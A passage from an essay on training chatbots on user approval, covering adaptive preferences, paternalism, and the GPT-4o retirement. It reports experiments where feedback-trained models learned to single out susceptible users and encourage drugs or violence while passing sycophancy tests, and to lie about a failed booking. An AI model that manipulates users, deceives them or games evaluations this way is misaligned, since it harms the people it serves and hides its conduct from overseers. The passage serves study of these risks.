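These axioms are compatible if people choose consistently. But experiments like the one with mugs contradict the second axiom, and the third and fourth then conflict. If the student's choices determine what is good for her, then what is good for her changes with the wording of the question. Keeping it the same requires ignoring some of her choices.

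Purification keeps the third axiom and gives up the fourth for some choices. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that this is hard to justify, because stable choices would be the natural evidence for stable underlying preferences, and purification is needed because the choices aren't stable. *Permissible preference purification*, a 2023 article on the same debate, says the critics go further and argue that true preferences sometimes depend on context.

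Although their title refers to an impossibility result, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev conclude only that it might be impossible to find a general method for getting from incoherent choices to true preferences. This still allows corrections in particular cases, such as that of the planner who misread her own figures. But their conclusion counts against a developer that runs all its ratings through one procedure and calls the result what users really want.

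### How much laundering can a developer attribute to the user?

The answer depends on what the user who gave the thumbs-up knows and whether her preference changes. The table below compares three users planning businesses that will lose money. The first hasn't noticed the problem. The second knows about it, and prefers praise in the evening and criticism in the morning. The third also knows, and prefers praise whenever she is asked. The writers in the debate weren't discussing chatbots, so the table extends their arguments to cover them.

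| | Hasn't noticed the loss | Knows, but wavers | Knows, and always prefers praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infante and colleagues | Correct a clear factual mistake | There may be no true preference to find | No error to correct |
| Bernheim and Rangel, as Thoma reads them | Discard the rating | No verdict | Follow her choice |
| Beck | Discard the rating | Make her attitudes coherent, using common beliefs about welfare to break ties | Follow her choice if it fits her other aims |
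| Goodin | Discard the rating | Look for her explicit or implicit preferences about which wish should win | Discount her choice if her other aims imply that she wants candour |
| Harsanyi | Ask what she would want if she knew | Ask what she would want with careful thought and a calm mind | Follow her choice unless it is malicious |

On every view, the developer may discount the rating from the planner who hasn't noticed the loss and still say it is following her preferences, as long as it has evidence that she misunderstood and would have wanted to know. If it deleted every thumbs-up given to excessive praise, it would also delete the ratings of people who knew what they were getting, and could no longer say it was applying their standard.

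The planner who wavers is a harder case, because the defenders of laundering disagree about whether she has a settled preference. If she has written in her settings that she wants blunt criticism, the developer can fairly say that criticism is her choice. Without such an instruction, her ratings don't settle the matter, and the developer could ask her or offer her both kinds of reply. Training the chatbot to be candid with everyone in her position may give them good advice, but it relies on the developer's own view of what good advice is.

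## What if the product shapes the preferences it then satisfies?

A user may come to prefer praise by using a chatbot that praises her. If she knows all the facts and still prefers praise whenever anyone asks, the developer seems to have nothing to correct. Suppose a woman is writing her first novel and shows each chapter to a chatbot. At first she slightly prefers encouraging comments. After a year of them, she can't bear criticism. If the chatbot had been blunt from the start, she might by now find praise useless. Either way, she would sincerely give a thumbs-up to the kind of comments she had grown used to.

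### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster took up this problem in "Sour grapes", an essay in the volume Sen and Williams edited. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If welfare means getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by being kept away from them. Elster objects that the fox's opinion can't justify keeping him from the grapes, because being kept from them caused it. He calls such a preference adaptive. It has adjusted to the fox's options without his noticing, because wanting what he can't have is unpleasant.

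People's tastes also change for better reasons, such as learning, and Elster tries to distinguish these changes from mere adjustment to circumstances. A farm labourer who doesn't want to live in a city may move there and come to like it. Elster suggests looking at what happens if he moves back. If he still prefers the city, he has probably learned what it offers, but if he is soon content with the countryside again, he was adjusting to wherever he lived. The test is imperfect, since an addiction can also outlast the circumstances that caused it.

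People also change their tastes on purpose, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it, because the person has noticed her frustration and decided what to do about it. Character planning usually leads a man in an imperfect marriage to cultivate his appreciation of his wife's good points, while sour grapes usually leads him to dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down. Sour grapes also tends to go too far, so that people want even less than they could have.

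Wishful thinking changes what a person believes about her situation instead of what she values. Someone who misses a promotion may decide that her superiors fear her ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is a change in how she values the job.

Elster thinks a change can be good even if it leaves people less satisfied. He imagines that the Industrial Revolution gave people more but raised their hopes faster, so that their satisfaction fell. Someone who only added up satisfaction would have to regret it. Elster replies that people also gained autonomy, because they stopped fitting their wants to a narrow life, and that this gain can sometimes outweigh the lost satisfaction. A blunt chatbot might similarly leave the novelist less pleased with her chapters because she could now see how much better they might be. Her lower ratings wouldn't show that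 the chatbot had served her badly.

### Deprivation, and the risk of dismissing people

Amartya Sen argued that we shouldn't judge how well people are doing by how satisfied they say they are, because people adapt to their circumstances. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, an especially deprived group. Sen's explanation was that people with little hope of improvement learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop complaining.

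The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew a similar lesson from Jayamma, a woman who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for lower pay than the men and did not protest, since that was how things were. Nussbaum responded by judging people's circumstances against a list of capabilities that everyone should have, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, whether or not they ask for them.

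In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader warned that outsiders are too quick to conclude that deprived people can't think for themselves. A woman who gives most of the food to her husband and sons may do so because she depends on them for her home and has decided that keeping their goodwill is worth going hungry, not because she believes she deserves less. If so, she needs other sources of income rather than lessons in self-respect. Khader still thinks some preferences are bad for the people who hold them, but she wants aid workers to find this out by talking with those people, and to look at their options before blaming their judgement.

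The warning applies to users who like flattery. Suppose the novelist's family ridicules her writing every day. She may want encouragement from a chatbot because she already gets more criticism than she can use. A developer that knew only her ratings could mistake a sensible preference for a damaged one. It could also wrongly treat her approval as proof that nothing was missing from her life.

### Can a product be justified by the wants it creates?

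Elster's fox adapts his preferences to a fence that nobody put up for that purpose. A company may play a larger part in shaping what its customers want. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, argued that manufacturers in rich countries create many of the wants they serve, actively through advertising and passively because people want what their neighbours have bought.

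Galbraith thought even strange or frivolous wants could be worth satisfying. If demons filled a man each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, it would be reasonable to help him find them. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them to greater efforts, he might ask whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith concluded that "one cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants". He argued that we can no longer assume people are better off when they have more, because their wants may have grown just as much, but he did not claim that they end up worse off.

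Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that people would not want most things if nobody produced them, but he thought we could not infer from this how much those things matter. Our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and Hayek did not think that having learned his taste for Jane Austen made it less important. Schools deliberately teach children to like poetry, and few people think this makes poetry worthless.

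Hayek also denied that producers control what people want. Each producer tries to, but their efforts conflict, and consumers influence one another even more than producers influence them. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want.

Hayek is right that a want can be important even though someone taught it to us, so a developer hasn't necessarily done wrong just because its chatbot has changed people's tastes. But his examples don't answer Galbraith's point about justification. Children whose school taught them to love pinball instead of poetry might be just as grateful, so anyone who thinks poetry was the better choice needs another reason, such as what poetry helps people understand. Similarly, the novelist's approval after a year of flattery does little to justify the flattery.

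Hayek's argument about competition is weaker for chatbots than for the advertising of his day. An advertisement gave everyone the same message in public, while a chatbot talks to each user privately and can adapt to what she says. Her neighbours' example is less likely to offset the chatbot's influence if they never see the conversation. Rival chatbots offer an alternative, but if their developers all train on thumbs-ups, competition may push the chatbots in the same direction. Still, the novelist has friends, books and other software, and no developer determines her tastes in Hayek's strong sense.

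### Two assistants and three sets of tastes

Economists found a way to study advertising without deciding whether the tastes it creates are legitimate. *Advertising and Welfare* (Dixit and Norman, 1976) compares the situations with and without an advertising campaign, first using people's tastes before the campaign and then their tastes after it. If both comparisons give the same answer, nobody has to choose which tastes to use.

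They found that firms with market power advertise too much even by the tastes that the advertising has created. Suppose a firm sells 100 units and spends $90 on a campaign. Buyers now like the product more, so the firm raises its price by $1 and still sells 100 units. It earns $100 more and keeps $10 after paying for the campaign. But the $100 came out of buyers' pockets, and they own exactly the goods they would have owned anyway. However much they now love the product, they could have had the same units for less, and the $90 of work that went into the campaign has produced nothing else. For small changes, the rule is

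$$\Delta W = \Delta \pi - x\,\Delta p$$

where *W* is total welfare measured by the new tastes, π is profit, *x* is the number of units sold and *p* is the price. A firm keeps advertising until a little more would add nothing to profit. At that point Δπ is zero, so if advertising raises the price, the last bit of it lowers welfare.

Shapiro (1980) replied in a comment, also called *Advertising and Welfare*, that the argument fails when there is more than one consumer. The campaign may change who buys the product and, judged by the new tastes, move it to people who value it more. So a change that wastes money on an average buyer can still benefit buyers as a group.

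We can compare two assistants in the same way, one that gives the novelist candid comments and one that flatters her. The invented numbers below show how much she would value a year with each assistant, compared with having none.

| | By her tastes before use | By her tastes after a year of candour | By her tastes after a year of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid assistant | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Flattering assistant | 6 | 3 | 7 |

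The user ends up preferring whichever of the two assistants she gets. If a developer gave each design to half its users and surveyed them a year later, both groups would be satisfied and glad they hadn't been given the other one. The developer can't use later approval to decide between the designs, because its choice of design determines which one users will approve of.

Comparing the candid assistant's 8 with the flattering one's 7 doesn't break the tie, because these figures come from people with different tastes, and a year of candour might also have made people stricter or more generous in their scoring. Dixit and Norman's method allows comparisons only within a column. The developer could use the first column, which records tastes that nobody has yet influenced, and choose flattery by 6 to 5. But a user's mild preference from before she had tried either assistant would then override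 the strong one she would form after trying candour.

The three columns can agree when flattery causes a loss that doesn't depend on her tastes. Suppose the flattering assistant also persuades her to pay a firm thousands of dollars to print a novel that nobody buys, and that this lowers her score by 4 units under any of her tastes. Flattery now scores 2, −1 and 3, so candour scores higher in every column. In a similar case in Steedman's *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, one trader spends part of his goods on changing another's tastes. She ends up with less of both the goods they trade, so she is worse off than without the advertising, whichever tastes we use. A developer can appeal to this kind of agreement when flattery loses people money or harms their health, but not when the only question is whether they should like being flattered.

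### Which of a user's preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem mathematically. In the usual model of a system that learns by trial and error, the system is in some state *s*, takes an action *a*, moves to a new state and receives a reward. Carroll and colleagues add θ, which stands for everything about the user that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her beliefs, moods and preferences. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Over *H* steps, its total reward is

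$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The formula doesn't specify whether θ means the user's preferences at the start (θ₀), at each moment (θₜ) or at the end (θ_H).

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and would value the first one at −100. But seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would value each one at +100. Suppose the system shows him three, and doing nothing counts as zero.

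By Bob's initial preferences, the total is −300, so the system should leave him alone. By his preferences at each moment, it is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so the system should convert him. By his final preferences, it is +300, and even a single conspiracy theory would be worth showing, because Bob, once converted, approves of it in retrospect.

Serving a user's initial preferences looks best here, but it can also go wrong. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will reinforce his beliefs and steer him back if he begins to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

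Training on approval does not fit neatly into one category of this scheme. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary training on human votes to using final preferences, because people judge a reply after it has already affected them. Such training can therefore reward a model for flattering its judges, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

After the update that made its model flatter users, OpenAI promised to give more weight to their long-term satisfaction. The same analysis suggests that this will help with some problems and may worsen others. A headline that tricks people into clicking earns a reward at once but loses their trust later, so a system that looks further ahead will avoid it. But changing a person's tastes may bring a net gain only after a delay. Converting Bob, for example, brings no net gain until the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple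 cases in which the user can change once and can't change back. If the best average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that adds up rewards at each moment will cause the change, provided it looks far enough ahead.

They also examine five other standards, none of which escapes the difficulty.

| What the system serves | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The preferences the user would have developed without it | It can't help her improve on them, and may still push the reluctant poet into poetry |
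| Her current preferences, but only in ways that leave their natural development unchanged | It may have to do almost nothing |
| Her current preferences, looking one step ahead | It can still trick her into clicking, and is worse at tasks that need planning |
| One set of preferences that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
| Only what every set of preferences she might come to have rates at least as highly as having no system | It often permits nothing, because her possible selves disagree |

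The last of these is the most cautious, and it would protect Bob, but it doesn't help the novelist's developer. All six scores in her table are above zero, so both assistants pass, and neither scores higher than the other under every set of tastes.

The examples are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows what each possible self would want. Even with that knowledge, the rewards don't show which changes are acceptable. Bob's rewards could equally describe a child who dreads piano lessons and comes to love them. Most of us would approve of the lessons and object to the conspiracy theories, but that distinction requires a judgement about music and truth, or about fair ways of influencing people.

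### Do chatbots change what people want?

An early experiment showed that training on approval can produce ways of winning it that nobody designed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-ups from users simulated by another model. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs or commit violence. When only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

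The obvious remedies were unreliable. In another setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is close to the fable, because a traveller who can't have a ticket ends up not wanting one. But Elster would call it manipulation, since the chatbot, rather than the traveller's own mind, adjusts the preference.

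The experiment is relevant to Hayek's concession about producers who deliberately determine wants. No one told the model to single out susceptible people. It learned to do so in training because this earned thumbs-ups, so a developer's good intentions are not enough to rule out such influence. The models were small by today's standards, though, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users susceptible. The experiment shows how a chatbot could target people, but it can't show whether real people's preferences would change, or for how long.

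*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of psychology research in which people's preferences shift as they act on them. After choosing between two things, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. The novelist has only a slight preference for encouragement, so if this finding applies to chatbots, even asking her to vote between two replies could strengthen the preference that the vote was supposed to measure. The paper also distinguishes passing wants from practical goals, identity and lasting values. A chatbot might easily make someone expect compliments without changing how much she values honesty.

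Trials with real chatbot users have measured something closer to dependence than to changed preferences. The four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab linked heavy use of ChatGPT to emotional dependence, but it did not compare candid responses with flattering ones. Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one, but they asked people immediately after one conversation whether they would return, so the answers may reflect an existing preference for support.

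The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from research on social media rather than chatbots. Allcott and colleagues found that social media use is habit-forming, but people can use a product more without valuing it more.

Some ChatGPT users said they preferred GPT-4o's manner to that of its successors. Months of using GPT-4o may have given them a taste for its warmth, or they may have liked warmth all along and said so only when OpenAI took it away. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask people about both styles at the start, randomly assign them a candid or a flattering assistant for several months, and then have everyone judge both. The results would replace the invented numbers in the novelist's table with real ones. None of these trials used this design, so the evidence for lasting changes in taste is weak. The argument that we can't use later approval to choose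 between two designs is sound, but we don't know how often chatbots change people enough for it to matter.

### Is a taste for flattery adaptive?

If chatbots do make people fonder of flattery, "sour grapes" is usually the wrong name for it. The fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them, whereas most users can get candour by asking the chatbot for it or opening a rival product. Elster himself argues that if someone is free to do otherwise, and knows it, necessity can't have shaped what she wants.

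Some cases, however, are real sour grapes. Suppose every literary agent has rejected the novelist, and she decides that professional editors know nothing and only her chatbot understands the book. The chatbot did not shut her out of publishing, but its praise makes it easier for her to stop wanting to be published. A lonely man who concludes that friends are overrated may be in the same position. Khader's advice is useful for these people, since better access to editors or company would help them more than a blunter chatbot would.

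A false belief is often the better explanation. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the flattering chatbot as fair or objective. If the novelist thinks she is getting an honest assessment, she may value honesty as much as ever and be wrong about where to find it. This resembles wishful thinking more than adaptation. In other cases the explanation may be habit. She knows the praise means little and would like to do without it, but she opens the app whenever a chapter goes badly. Or she may have learned something true about herself, for example that she writes twice as much when someone is kind to her.

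These explanations call for different responses, but a thumbs-up looks the same in all of them. Elster's test of moving people back and forth would help separate them. If the novelist spends months with a candid assistant and then returns to the flattering one, a preference based on learning should survive both moves. A habit should weaken slowly while she is away from the flattering assistant. An adaptive preference should shift to whichever assistant she is using. A false belief might disappear without any move, once she compares the chatbot's comments with those of an editor she trusts. The results would often be mixed, and the test takes months, whereas Nie and colleagues usually tested a new model for a week.

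A defender of neutrality could propose that the developer tell new users how each assistant is likely to change them and let them choose which kind of writer to become. This is the best answer available, because it turns an unnoticed influence into something like character planning. Kanwal and Tran similarly want people to endorse, on reflection, the changes in their values, though an endorsement that comes only afterwards may be another product of the change.

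Choosing in advance has limits too. The reluctant poet would have chosen poetry. The novelist can't fully know what it is like to enjoy criticism, and the developer would have to describe it to her in words that make it sound either appealing or bleak. But she would still have had a say in how the assistant changed her, which she doesn't get when a developer trains it on the thumbs-ups of people it has already changed.

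## Is it paternalism to withhold what users approve of?

A developer that no longer trusts the novelist's thumbs-ups could train its chatbot to give her candid comments, even though she has come to prefer praise. She might object that this is paternalistic, because it is her novel and she never asked the company to look after her. Defenders of training on approval could use her objection to argue that following users may be the respectful choice, even if it isn't a neutral one.

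### What makes an act paternalistic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) proposes that an act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, she hasn't consented to it, and the only reason for it is the belief that it will benefit her.

Philosophers also distinguish soft from hard paternalism. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, but would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. A chatbot that tells the meal-box planner she will lose $2 a box is not even a soft paternalist, since it leaves her free to go ahead. The novelist's case is less clear if she knows the praise is inflated and still wants it.

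Withholding praise doesn't obviously interfere with the user. The encyclopedia describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves money for her with a sibling, to spend in her interest. He distrusts her judgement, but she had no legal claim to the money, so he doesn't seem to restrict her liberty. A developer doesn't owe anyone flattery either. However, the definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* covers omissions, and it counts interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on her liberty.

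Whether withholding praise is paternalistic depends largely on what the chatbot does when a writer asks for encouragement. If it is candid by default but encourages her on request, she loses almost nothing. If she asks only for encouragement and it insists on criticism because criticism would be good for her, it overrules her on a matter that is mainly her own business. The developer's reason matters too. A company is not being paternalistic if it stops its chatbot from calling a weak chapter brilliant on the grounds that this would be a lie. Nor is it being paternalistic if it refuses to flatter a man who is pushing his sister out of the family business out of concern for the sister.

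Flattery can itself be paternalistic. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a teacher who is less than honest with a student about the student's lack of philosophical ability. A chatbot that hides a novel's faults to spare the writer's feelings treats her as someone who can't bear the truth. If the developer allows the flattery only to keep her subscription, it isn't paternalism, because the developer isn't acting for her good, but she has no more reason to welcome it.

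### The cafeteria

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argue that people who object to paternalism often have no alternative to offer. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), they imagine the director of a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make her customers best off, to make them as obese as possible, to give them what she thinks they would choose on their own, or at random.

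The last option may be impossible, though it sounds the most respectful, because customers who take cake when cake comes first and fruit when fruit comes first may have nothing they would choose on their own. The director has to put the food in some order, so Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should pick the order that is best for her customers, while leaving them free to take anything. They call this libertarian paternalism. Their main evidence is that enrolment in retirement savings plans rose dramatically when employers enrolled workers unless they opted out, instead of waiting for them to opt in.

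A chatbot's developer is in a similar position. When someone uploads a chapter and types "Thoughts?", the reply must have some tone, and many users will have no firm preference. Training on thumbs-ups resembles the director's last option, and it has the same weakness if people come to like whichever tone they get.

The argument shows only that the director can't avoid influencing her customers. She can still avoid paternalism, because Sunstein and Thaler count a policy as paternalistic only if it aims to make the choosers better off. A director who arranged the food at random, or put the most profitable dishes first, would influence people without being paternalistic. The argument also applies only where people lack settled preferences. If the novelist has written "be blunt" in her settings, the developer knows what she would choose.

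In their later book *Nudge*, Sunstein and Thaler said the aim should be to make people better off "as judged by themselves". More than one arrangement can meet that standard. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes Sunstein's concession that some people will agree they are better off whichever way they are nudged, so that choosing between the nudges requires some further view of welfare. The novelist, who would end up glad to have had either assistant, is one of these people.

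### Widening people's options

The economist Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, rejects the director's question. In a passage from his book quoted in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage* (Collins, 2018), he says that he is neither a benevolent autocrat nor an adviser to one. He wants economists to advise individuals on how to pursue their common interests, and he thinks paternalism has no place in such advice.

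Sugden's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* proposes judging economic arrangements by opportunity instead. By this standard, people do well when they can satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on at the time of each choice. Their preferences needn't be consistent, and nobody has to work out what they would want if they thought more clearly.

In *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, Sugden (2018) gives an example in which he plans on a Friday to spend Saturday tidying the garden. When the sun comes out, he drives to the beach instead and wants crab sandwiches. The café there has plenty because its owner saw the forecast and expected people to come on impulse. She prepared for the preference he was going to have rather than for his plan. Sugden thinks this is a service to him, even though she predicted his behaviour better than he did.

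He and Ben McQuillin illustrate the point with a model. Each person starts with one unit of wine and one unit of money, which stands for everything else, to consume over two periods. In the first period, people want a quarter of their spending to go to wine and expect to feel the same later, but in the second they want three quarters to go to it. If nobody anticipates the change, each person drinks half a unit in each period. If traders anticipate it, competition keeps the price at one unit of money per unit of wine throughout. Each person then drinks a quarter of a unit in the first period, sells half a unit, buys it back in the second period, and drinks three quarters of a unit.

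The traders have helped people drink more than they had planned. Sugden regards each person as the same agent throughout, who got what she wanted in each period, though someone who sided with the planning self would object. By Sugden's reasoning, a developer that foresees the novelist will want praise after a bad day, and has it ready, is serving her well.

This is an attractive defence of giving people what they like, but it doesn't support everything training on approval involves. Sugden values a range of options, whereas training one model on everyone's thumbs-ups can leave people who want candour with less of it. He also objects when firms obscure what they are selling. According to Collins, his remedies include clearer prices, calorie counts on menus and cooling-off periods, and he wouldn't consider a calorie count a failure if customers kept ordering the same food. A chatbot would meet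 a similar standard if it labelled its praise as encouragement, but not if it let users mistake that praise for an impartial assessment.

### Who is the better judge?

Goodin defends overriding people in some cases, in a chapter on the principle that each person is the best judge of her own interests. He rejects three strong versions of that principle. A person can't be the *only* judge of her interests, because then other people couldn't make sense of what she says about them. We also can't defer to her on the ground that only she will suffer from a mistake, since other people often suffer too. The value of taking responsibility for one's own life may justify letting her decide, but it doesn't justify forcing her to decide if she would rather not.

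That leaves the claim that people usually know their own interests better than anyone else does. Goodin accepts this as a generalisation with exceptions. People judge badly when they have to weigh probabilities, when the consequences are far off, and when their will is weak and they adjust their opinions to excuse what they do. The consequences of the borrower's loan are far off, and the novelist who opens the app whenever a chapter goes badly may have a weak will.

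Even then, somebody else has to be a better judge. Goodin thinks public officials can be, because they have no personal stake in the individual's decision and so escape the pressures that distort her judgement. They also work with statistics, so they know that an accident will happen to someone even if each person thinks it won't happen to her. And they answer to voters, who will remove them if they stray too far from what is good for people. He doesn't claim that this works perfectly.

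A chatbot company can see how thousands of similar conversations went, which no user can. But it also has a financial interest in what users decide about their own use, because it earns more when they subscribe and return. OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo, which set a target for daily users, shows how directly that interest can affect the people who design the product.

A company's interest in keeping users doesn't make all its decisions equally suspect. If a company says flattery is good for its users, and flattery also increases use, we should be suspicious. If it makes the chatbot more candid and expects to lose users, that interest can't easily explain the decision. The company may still have other selfish reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits or saving the cost of running an old model.

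Users can hold a company to account by leaving or complaining, but they don't elect the people who write its rules, and leaving doesn't show which rule a user objected to. Goodin expects voters to judge officials broadly and over the longer term. Clicks and subscriptions often reward what pleases people now, so a company that depends on them is under pressure to satisfy the preferences that Goodin thinks officials should sometimes override. His argument may support public rules for chatbots, but it gives a company paid through usage little authority to overrule its users.

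### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI faced accusations of paternalism when it replaced GPT-4o. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI also removed most users' access to the old model. Many users disliked the change, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that they called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic".

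OpenAI soon reversed its decision. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that it did so within 24 hours, while Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) says only that it did so within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that the model returned for paying subscribers.

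Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Others complained about how OpenAI had made the decision. One user compared the company to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a plate and says, "you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

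Among the 31 posts that described the change in terms such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about rights, consent or users' say in decisions, compared with about 15% of the rest. Expressions of grief showed no similar pattern. Thirty-one posts are very few, and the whole sample came from 381 accounts, so it can't show what most users thought. But it suggests that some people objected to losing the choice as well as the model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes users writing in Japanese and English who asked for the option of using the earlier model.

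The clearest case of paternalism came in September, while GPT-4o was still available. OpenAI began to move some conversations on sensitive or emotional topics to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Wu reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that this could happen in the middle of a chat. The company overrode the user's explicit choice, apparently to protect her. A soft paternalist could defend this for someone in a crisis who may not be thinking clearly. It is harder to defend for a widow who wants to talk about her husband with the model she picked. Mill's principle would allow the system to pause the chat, explain the concern and let her switch back.

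On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and newer models had improved in personality and creative work, and it pointed to the new personality settings. The protests resumed, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts on X from August 2025 to March 2026, which shows that the campaign lasted but not how many people took part.

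The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. With hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people. If the figure covers all users, it also includes free users, for whom OpenAI had not restored GPT-4o. Subscribers had to select the old model, while the new one was the default.

OpenAI said the withdrawal would let it concentrate on the models most people use, which is an ordinary business reason. But Wu notes that OpenAI had earlier listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4o, so concern for users may have played a part. If the motives were mixed, the withdrawal doesn't fit the encyclopedia's definition, which requires the person's own good to be the only reason, though the encyclopedia also discusses whether that condition is too strict.

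Some people saw the protests as a reason to retire the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. This warning is a reason to doubt that the protests are good evidence of how good GPT-4o was for people, but it doesn't answer the complaint about choice, because adults are generally free to keep friends who are bad for them.

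Sugden's standard counts against the withdrawal too, but it doesn't require a company to supply a product at a loss. In his competitive market, someone would keep selling GPT-4o if enough people would pay what it costs to run, but only OpenAI can sell it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported one way around this, since OpenAI still offered a form of GPT-4o to software developers. Wu found, however, that on 17 February OpenAI removed the version closest to ChatGPT's, leaving a fixed copy from November 2024 as the most recent. Lai suggests that companies plan for such endings, for instance by offering optional access to old models or ways to carry part of the relationship over to a new one. Even a replacement may not last. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, feedback about GPT-4o shaped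 GPT-5.1, which OpenAI then withdrew from ChatGPT on 11 March.

### What developers say they aim for

Anthropic and OpenAI now both reject engagement for its own sake and warn against paternalism. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We return to such a person because they add something to our lives, not out of compulsion. The constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection. It treats flattery as corrosive but moralising as disrespectful, and when a legal activity endangers only the user, it generally favours the user's autonomy.

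OpenAI's Model Spec also leaves the final decision to the user, but it is stricter about dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section, which users cannot override, against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

The novelist would probably get much the same treatment under both documents. They differ on someone who wants to rely on a chatbot emotionally. Anthropic asks what she would endorse on reflection, which Claude has to guess, so the answer could vary from person to person. OpenAI has settled part of the question for everyone with a fixed rule, which is easier to check and leaves less for the model to guess, but gives less weight to a user who has thought about it and disagrees.

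### A mode for people's long-term good

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and want developers to offer at least one mode that they train and test for long-term wellbeing. Users would have to opt in, and developers could still train the ordinary chatbot on approval. Users would also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

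Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking about a partner's ambiguous messages. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine reply once, but over several weeks such replies can stop her from facing the truth, even though users would approve of each one. Anderson and colleagues suggest comparing whole conversations instead and favouring those that people later regret less. An easier method is to score single replies for behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, once researchers have checked that this behaviour leads to better outcomes.

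One objection is that training for wellbeing would give the developer more power. The developer has to decide what wellbeing is and ask people about their lives days or weeks later. Anderson and colleagues also want the mode to watch for signs such as lost sleep or dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions. A company that ran this mode would learn much more about its users than one that only counts thumbs-ups, and it would have a reason to act on what it learned. It could also come to believe that using the product more is best for its users.

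Anderson and colleagues answer that users should be able to leave the mode or overrule it, that the assistant should briefly explain why it disagrees, and that developers should disclose what each mode is trained to achieve. They also want follow-up questions to be optional and to collect as little information as possible. These safeguards would make the mode much less paternalistic, because a user who asks for a coach has consented to being challenged. The developer would still have the power to define wellbeing, but the cafeteria argument is a fair reply, since a developer that trains on approval also influences people's lives, usually without telling them what it is aiming for.

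### How far settings hand the choice back

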